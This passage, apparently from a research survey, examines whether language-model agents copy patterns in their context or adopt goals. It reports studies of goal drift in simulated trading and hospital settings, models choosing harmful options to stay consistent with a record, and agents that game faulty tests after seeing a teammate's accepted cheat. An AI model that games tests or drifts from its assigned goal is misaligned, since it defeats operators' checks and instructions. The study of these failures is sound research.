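In the earlier example, three solved sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 are followed by 68 − 60. An experimenter might add the instruction "Ignore the pattern in the answers and work out the sum". A reply of 4 then suggests that the model continued the pattern, and a reply of 8 suggests that it followed the instruction. Either conclusion could be wrong, and checking takes two more prompts, one with the sum alone and one with the examples and the sum but no instruction. The table shows invented accuracy figures for four models on many such items.

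| Sum alone | Examples only | Examples and instruction | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The model can't do the sums, so its errors reveal nothing about the instruction |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | The pattern never misled the model, so the instruction had nothing to do |
| 95% | 20% | 20% | The model continues the pattern despite the instruction |
| 95% | 20% | 90% | The instruction changed what the model did |

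Someone who ran only the conflict test would see the same 20% in the first and third rows and would probably rank the second model above the fourth.

Camassa and Shiller's shortest conversations contain one contrary reply, so they lack the first of these baselines. This matters most for instructions that a model might resist anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the fixed-answer instructions that agreed with its training, such as repeating "I love being helpful", but only 6% of those that went against it, such as "I hate being helpful". In the second case, the contrary examples said "I love being helpful", which the model might have preferred to write even without examples. The missing baseline matters less for other results. OLMo 3.1 32B followed fixed-answer instructions 85% of the time after one contrary reply and never after 16, so it was able to comply and the added examples must have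 caused the drop.

Even in the last row of the table, the model might be doing arithmetic just because the instruction mentions working out a sum, whatever the rest of it says. The experimenter can check by reversing the instruction, as with "correctly" and "incorrectly". If the model understood the instruction, it should reply 8 after "Ignore the pattern in the answers and work out the sum" and 4 after "Continue the pattern in the answers and don't work out the sum".

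## Goals taken up from context

A model working as an agent takes actions with software tools and reads the results. After thirty steps, its context contains the original instruction and a long record of actions, which may be its own or another agent's. Its next action could continue the pattern in that record, or it could serve a goal that the model took from the instruction or inferred from the record.

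### What a goal predicts

Suppose a record shows an agent deleting old log files every hour from a server whose disk is nearly full, and a second agent takes over. If the second agent has taken up the goal of freeing space, it should try something else, such as compressing old backups, when the log files run out. It should leave the log files alone if they turn out to be on a different disk. It should stop once the full disk has plenty of room. An agent that only repeats the recorded action will keep trying to delete log files in all three situations.

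Animal psychologists use similar tests, and *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two of them. In one, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then food starts to arrive whether or not it presses. In the other, called outcome devaluation, the animal eats its fill of the food before it gets another chance to press. An animal pressing to get the food will press less in both cases. A habit continues after devaluation because a familiar cue triggers it, whatever the outcome is now worth.

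Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose testing language-model agents with outcome devaluation. The agent would first learn which responses earn which rewards. The experimenter would then make one reward worthless, with or without telling the agent, and test the agent without feedback so that it learns nothing new. Their agent would learn through weight updates, but the test also suits an agent whose only experience is in its context.

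An agent that carries on as before may have missed the change. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained students for one or three days to press keys for money, then made one of the outcomes cost them money. Students who misunderstood the change were more likely to keep pressing for that outcome. They seemed to be acting out of habit but were probably still trying to earn money. An experimenter who changes an agent's goal therefore needs to check that the agent noticed.

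Persistence is weak evidence of a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, which looks like determination. Consistent failure is also ambiguous, because the agent may lack the ability rather than the goal. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) begins with ordinary tests of what the agent can do.

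### Drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having four models manage a fictional investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of the context, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent read news and stock data and used tools to buy and sell stocks. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

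In one setting, the agent received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. Once an agent had drifted, it also received articles approving of its strategy. In another setting, the agent had to pursue the other goal until the fund reached a target, then return to its main goal.

The main score compares a test run with a baseline run that has neither pressure nor a temporary goal:

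drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the result is negative

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to its main goal. If that share is 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, drift is 0.2. A second score measures failure to sell as the share of the final portfolio still in the temporary goal's stocks, minus the same share in the baseline run.

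The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now old. When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits showed drift of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 quarters of pressure, and agents told to minimise emissions showed drift of 0.25 to 0.37. The most effective messages appealed to the models' helpfulness, for example by arguing that higher returns would help pension funds. Some of this drift may have been sensible, since emails from a fund's stakeholders are evidence of what the fund wants. A firmer prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

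Drift returned when agents had to switch goals, even with the firmer prompt, and it grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

An agent can resist pressure just by repeating its first purchases, so low drift in the pressure setting does not show that it is pursuing a goal. Switching goals is a better test because the agent has to do something different from everything it has done so far.

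### Three attempts to find the cause

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift after a switch. The first was distance, since a longer temporary phase puts more tokens between the system prompt and the decision. They replaced the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and still applied pressure afterwards. Drift was much lower on almost every measure and hardly rose with length, so distance alone doesn't explain the drift.

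The second explanation was that the agent continues the pattern of its earlier behaviour. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages from the temporary phase but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with a meaningless sentence of random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless replies. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to do worst in this one, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. They call the result "only suggestive", although they name pattern-matching as the primary mechanism when summarising the three experiments.

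The drift score also doesn't distinguish an agent that has stopped working from one that is working towards something else. An agent that copies the meaningless sentence never uses its tools, so it buys nothing. Its φ is 0, the same as if it had spent its entire budget on the other goal's stocks, and both agents receive the maximum drift score. Reporting separately how often agents used their tools would distinguish these two cases. The experiment shows that a run of bad replies can disrupt an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent took up a new goal or that ordinary drift has the same cause.

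The third explanation was that some models remind themselves of the main goal during the temporary phase. To test this, the researchers swapped the histories, so that GPT-4o mini continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record and vice versa. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it had after its own record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed some drift, which had never happened when it switched goals after its own record. However, most individual differences were not significant, and a large gap between the two models remained. The swap also changed two things at once, the series of purchases and the model's written reasons for them.

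### Inheriting another agent's record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. The system prompt told the agents to maximise profits, and the messages pressed them to reduce emissions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters, but GPT-4o-mini still drifted.

The researchers then used context conditioning, in which a model continues from a record placed in its context. They took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters and had each of the newer models take over for the next ten. Their score describes the agent's current position:

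drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

S is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in other stocks, and T is the total budget. An agent that puts 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in others scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5 instead of the maximum, which avoids the earlier problem with unused tools.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift and generally increased it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. All the models were given the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have produced a different ranking.

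In a harder version, models took over after GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 quarters reducing emissions as a temporary goal, then ten more in which it should have been maximising profits. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old holdings.

In one transcript from this version, Qwen3-235B noted that the fund's emissions were 97.1 million tons a quarter, below the target of 100 million, but still recommended the lowest-emission stock to keep reducing them. Meeting the target should have ended that phase. The model read both numbers correctly and carried on anyway, as would be expected if it was repeating an earlier pattern.

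Unclear instructions caused some of what looked like drift. The system prompt in these experiments said that the agent's whole budget included money already invested. When Menon and colleagues removed that sentence, GPT-5-mini no longer fully returned to the profit goal, possibly because the prompt didn't make clear that it was supposed to sell anything.

### Changing the goal without notice

In their reversal test, Menon and colleagues had each model build its own record by maximising profits for 15 quarters. They then edited the system prompt at the start of the context to call for minimal emissions, and let the model continue for ten more quarters. They counted a run as a switch if the average drift from the old profit goal was above 0.8.

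The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once, breaking the pattern of all their earlier purchases, so literal copying can't explain their behavior. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept buying for profit. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Its context didn't mention the edit, so its inference that the earlier purchases had been a mistake was reasonable.

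The failures are harder to interpret because the model might not have noticed the edit, like the students who misunderstood the change in their task, or it might have noticed and given more weight to the record. In one failed run, the standard Claude ranked the stocks by growth and never mentioned emissions as a goal, which fits better with not having noticed the edit. An experimenter could check this without affecting the original run by copying the context just after the edit and asking the model, in the copy, to state its current goal.

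Another test gave models conflicting goals, with no other pressure. The system prompt called for profits, and a user message directly after it called for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B followed it next most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user.

Whether a model obeyed the system prompt over a user did not predict whether it would resist an inherited record of actions. Qwen3-235B was among the better models when a user contradicted the system prompt, but among the worst after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed an edited system prompt but not one that a user contradicted. A test with two explicit instructions therefore can't replace a test with a long record of actions.

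### A weaker effect in a hospital queue

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. News reports, warnings and patient deaths put pressure on it to prioritize by medical need instead. The drift score was the number of pairs in which an uninsured patient was ahead of an insured one, divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, the largest number possible is four. If one uninsured patient is ahead of both insured patients and the other is last, two pairs are in the wrong order and the score is 0.5.

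Most of the newer models resisted the pressure here too, though less consistently than in the trading simulation. When they took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift notably. In the version with a temporary goal, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully.

Inherited drift is therefore not a fixed property of a model. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to confuse a model than managing a portfolio, and that the length of the record and the models' own values may also matter. The last possibility makes drift in the hospital particularly hard to interpret, since a model that treats the sickest patient first may be objecting to its instructions on ethical grounds. Each hospital experiment also used only five random seeds, while the trading simulation used ten.

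### A pattern or a precedent

An agent that takes over a record could treat it as a pattern to continue or as evidence of what the operator accepts. People treat a record as evidence when they start a job and find that a colleague has ignored a written policy for years without anyone objecting. In the trading simulation, the evidence was stronger because agents that drifted received messages praising the change. A model that read GPT-4o-mini's record could have inferred that the fund now preferred low emissions, even though the instruction to ignore emissions was still in the system prompt.

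Pattern continuation and inference predict different results if the experimenter keeps the purchases but removes the praise, or adds a note that the previous agent had malfunctioned. A model that continues the pattern should drift from its assigned goal as much as before, while one that treats the record as evidence should return to that goal. Camassa and Shiller ran a similar test by telling models that the earlier replies had been fixed in advance.

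Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested models on the same record of past decisions with and without an instruction to stay consistent with it. Each of 100 scenarios described three harmful decisions already taken and offered four options for the next one, two of them safe. With a neutral system prompt, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful option. When the system prompt also asked for consistency with the earlier decisions, they chose a harmful option in 91% to 98% of scenarios. When the earlier decisions were safe, none of the 17 models tested chose a harmful option more than 8% of the time under the same instruction.

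A model that only copied the pattern would have continued the harmful record under both prompts, but the record influenced these four models only when the operator endorsed it. Because the endorsement was explicit, the result shows that the models can use a record to work out what an instruction requires, but not whether they would infer approval from a record nobody had commented on. The record of three decisions was also much shorter than the one of 30 quarters, and the models answered without written reasoning.

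Other models did continue the record under the neutral prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a harmful option in 76% of scenarios, but this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options. Some of its choices therefore reflected the order of the options rather than the record.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A team of agents creates the same ambiguity, because each agent can read what the others have done and whether it was accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to the faulty test anyway. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna.

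Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. The table shows what changed that rate in later ones.

| What the agent had seen | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% | 4% after seeing only honest work |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
| No cheat, only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% | 6% without the sentence |
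| No cheat, only honest code that had failed the faulty test | 14% | 0% with no earlier work to read |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 70% | 32% with no earlier work to read on that problem |
| Notes from another agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% if that agent had seen no earlier work |

When an AI reviewer checked the work, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated themselves. This could be evidence of copying, since an agent that used the record to learn what the operator wanted should have avoided a rejected method. It could also be the behaviour of agents whose only goal was to pass, because the rejected code still showed them how to get past the faulty test.

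The odds of an agent cheating were about 22 times as high when the record marked a cheat as accepted as when it marked the same cheat as rejected, reported a reversed acceptance or gave no label. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. If agents were only copying, the label would make no difference, because the code to copy is the same in every case.

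Copying is an even weaker explanation for the two conditions in which agents saw no example of cheating. One sentence about how acceptance worked was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat. Every agent that cheated in the first experiment also wrote its own code. The idea of tailoring code to the test spread, rather than specific code, and some agents came up with that idea themselves.

The carry-over to new problems is also evidence against literal copying, because a cheat written for one faulty test does not pass another. But it is not strong evidence of a lasting goal, because within one conversation the agent could still read the earlier cheat, and often one of its own, and apply the same idea again. When a fresh agent received only written notes, most of the effect disappeared. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem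 cheated on it.

Seeing an accepted cheat did not affect every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw one in 84 cases and reported the faulty test each time. Adding a note to the record that the test was known to be faulty cut gpt-4.1's cheating from 86% to 44%. The code was unchanged, so about half of the model's cheating depended on how it understood the situation.

### Crossing actions with goals

In all these experiments, the earlier actions and the goal they served went together. An agent that inherited purchases of low-emission stocks could have copied the purchases or adopted the goal of reducing emissions. Research on infants suggests a way to distinguish copying an action from adopting its goal.

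In the Woodward paradigm, an infant repeatedly watches someone reach for one of two objects. The experimenter then swaps the objects, and the person either repeats the movement, which now leads to the other object, or makes a new movement to reach the original object. In a version reported in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds at the old movement towards the other object and 7.30 seconds at the new movement towards the original object. Of the 24 infants, 19 looked longer at the old movement. The infants seem to have paid more attention to what the person was reaching for than to how the arm moved.

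The record must include a choice. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* discusses how infants usually don't show this effect if only one object was present at first. This may be because repeatedly reaching for the only object available reveals little about what the person wants.

Another well-known experiment kept the action the same and changed the apparent reason for it. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues repeated it in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012). A woman switched on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 10 of 14 infants copied the head movement. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 4 of 14 did, as if they understood that she had used her head because her hands were occupied.

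But the blanket was also distracting. Beisert and colleagues let a third group of infants get used to seeing the woman wrapped in it before she touched the lamp. Her hands were just as occupied, yet 11 of 15 infants copied her. An experimenter who changes the reason for an action therefore has to keep the rest of the scene equally noticeable.

For language models, we can combine the two approaches in a two-by-two design. Suppose an agent takes over the weekly purchase of printer paper. It gets a record of the past ten weeks that lists the prices and emissions of four suppliers and shows which one the previous agent chose each week. The record has four versions. The previous agent always chose Alder in two of them and always chose Birch in the other two. In one version of each pair, the chosen supplier always had the lowest price, and in the other it always had the lowest emissions. Only the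 figures and the supplier's name differ, so no version is more eye-catching than another.

This week, Alder charges €12, Birch €11, Cedar €7 and Dogwood €14. Dogwood has the lowest emissions. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Earlier purchases | What the chosen supplier always had | An agent that copies the action | An agent that adopts the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder every week | Lowest price | Alder | Cedar |
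| Alder every week | Lowest emissions | Alder | Dogwood |
| Birch every week | Lowest price | Birch | Cedar |
| Birch every week | Lowest emissions | Birch | Dogwood |

The first two rows have the same actions but different goals, and the first and third have the same goal but different actions. A copier changes its choice only when the earlier supplier changes, while an agent that has adopted the goal does so only when the goal changes. An agent that ignores the record and always saves money would choose Cedar in all four rows, so with only the first row, it would look as if it had learned from the record. Over many such weeks, a likelihood ratio can show which explanation fits the choices best.

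Choosing Cedar or Dogwood still doesn't prove that the agent has adopted a goal. It could be following an abstract pattern, "pick the supplier with the lowest number in this column", without aiming to save money or cut emissions. Critics of research on scheming want studies to rule out simpler explanations of this kind.

A goal is defined by the choices it predicts, and those choices can distinguish it from the column rule. Suppose Cedar still lists the lowest price but adds €10 for delivery, while Dogwood drops its price to €9 with free delivery. After a record of low-price purchases, the column rule still predicts Cedar, but an agent that wants to save money should choose Dogwood. If the storeroom is already full, an agent trying to keep it stocked cheaply should buy nothing, while one that copies the supplier or follows the column rule should buy again.

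### What stated goals and reasoning add

At the end of each run that combined a goal switch with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked the agents what goal they were following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of these runs. Across the models, the answers closely matched the drift scores.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent writes its answer after reading its own purchases. Anyone who read a long list of profitable stocks would probably guess that the goal was profit. Schulz and Scheuber found the same weakness in a study that gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire after stories of trauma. Models from other developers, shown only the texts, predicted how much a person's score would rise after the stories and fall after a relaxation exercise. The original result therefore couldn't distinguish an anxiety-like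 state from a continuation of the text. An experimenter could test goals the same way, by giving other models the record of purchases and asking what goal the agent will state. If they predict its answer, its answer can't be used to tell whether the agent has adopted the goal.

Written reasoning is most useful when it doesn't match the action. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its only objective and named two poor performers as candidates for sale. It then kept both because it had no explicit orders to sell. This would count as departing from the goal under a drift score, but the model had the right goal and seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do.

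Vaid's agents often cited the acceptance of an earlier cheat as their reason for cheating, but Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed only the label. Measurements of internal activity in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission to cheat, its activity averaged 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after an unlabelled one, but the margins of error overlapped.

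A stated goal can also be used to predict what an agent will do. If the agent buying paper says it is trying to save money, it should choose Dogwood once Cedar's delivery charge makes Dogwood cheaper. If it still chooses Cedar, and can add up the prices correctly when asked, its statement did not describe what guided the purchase.
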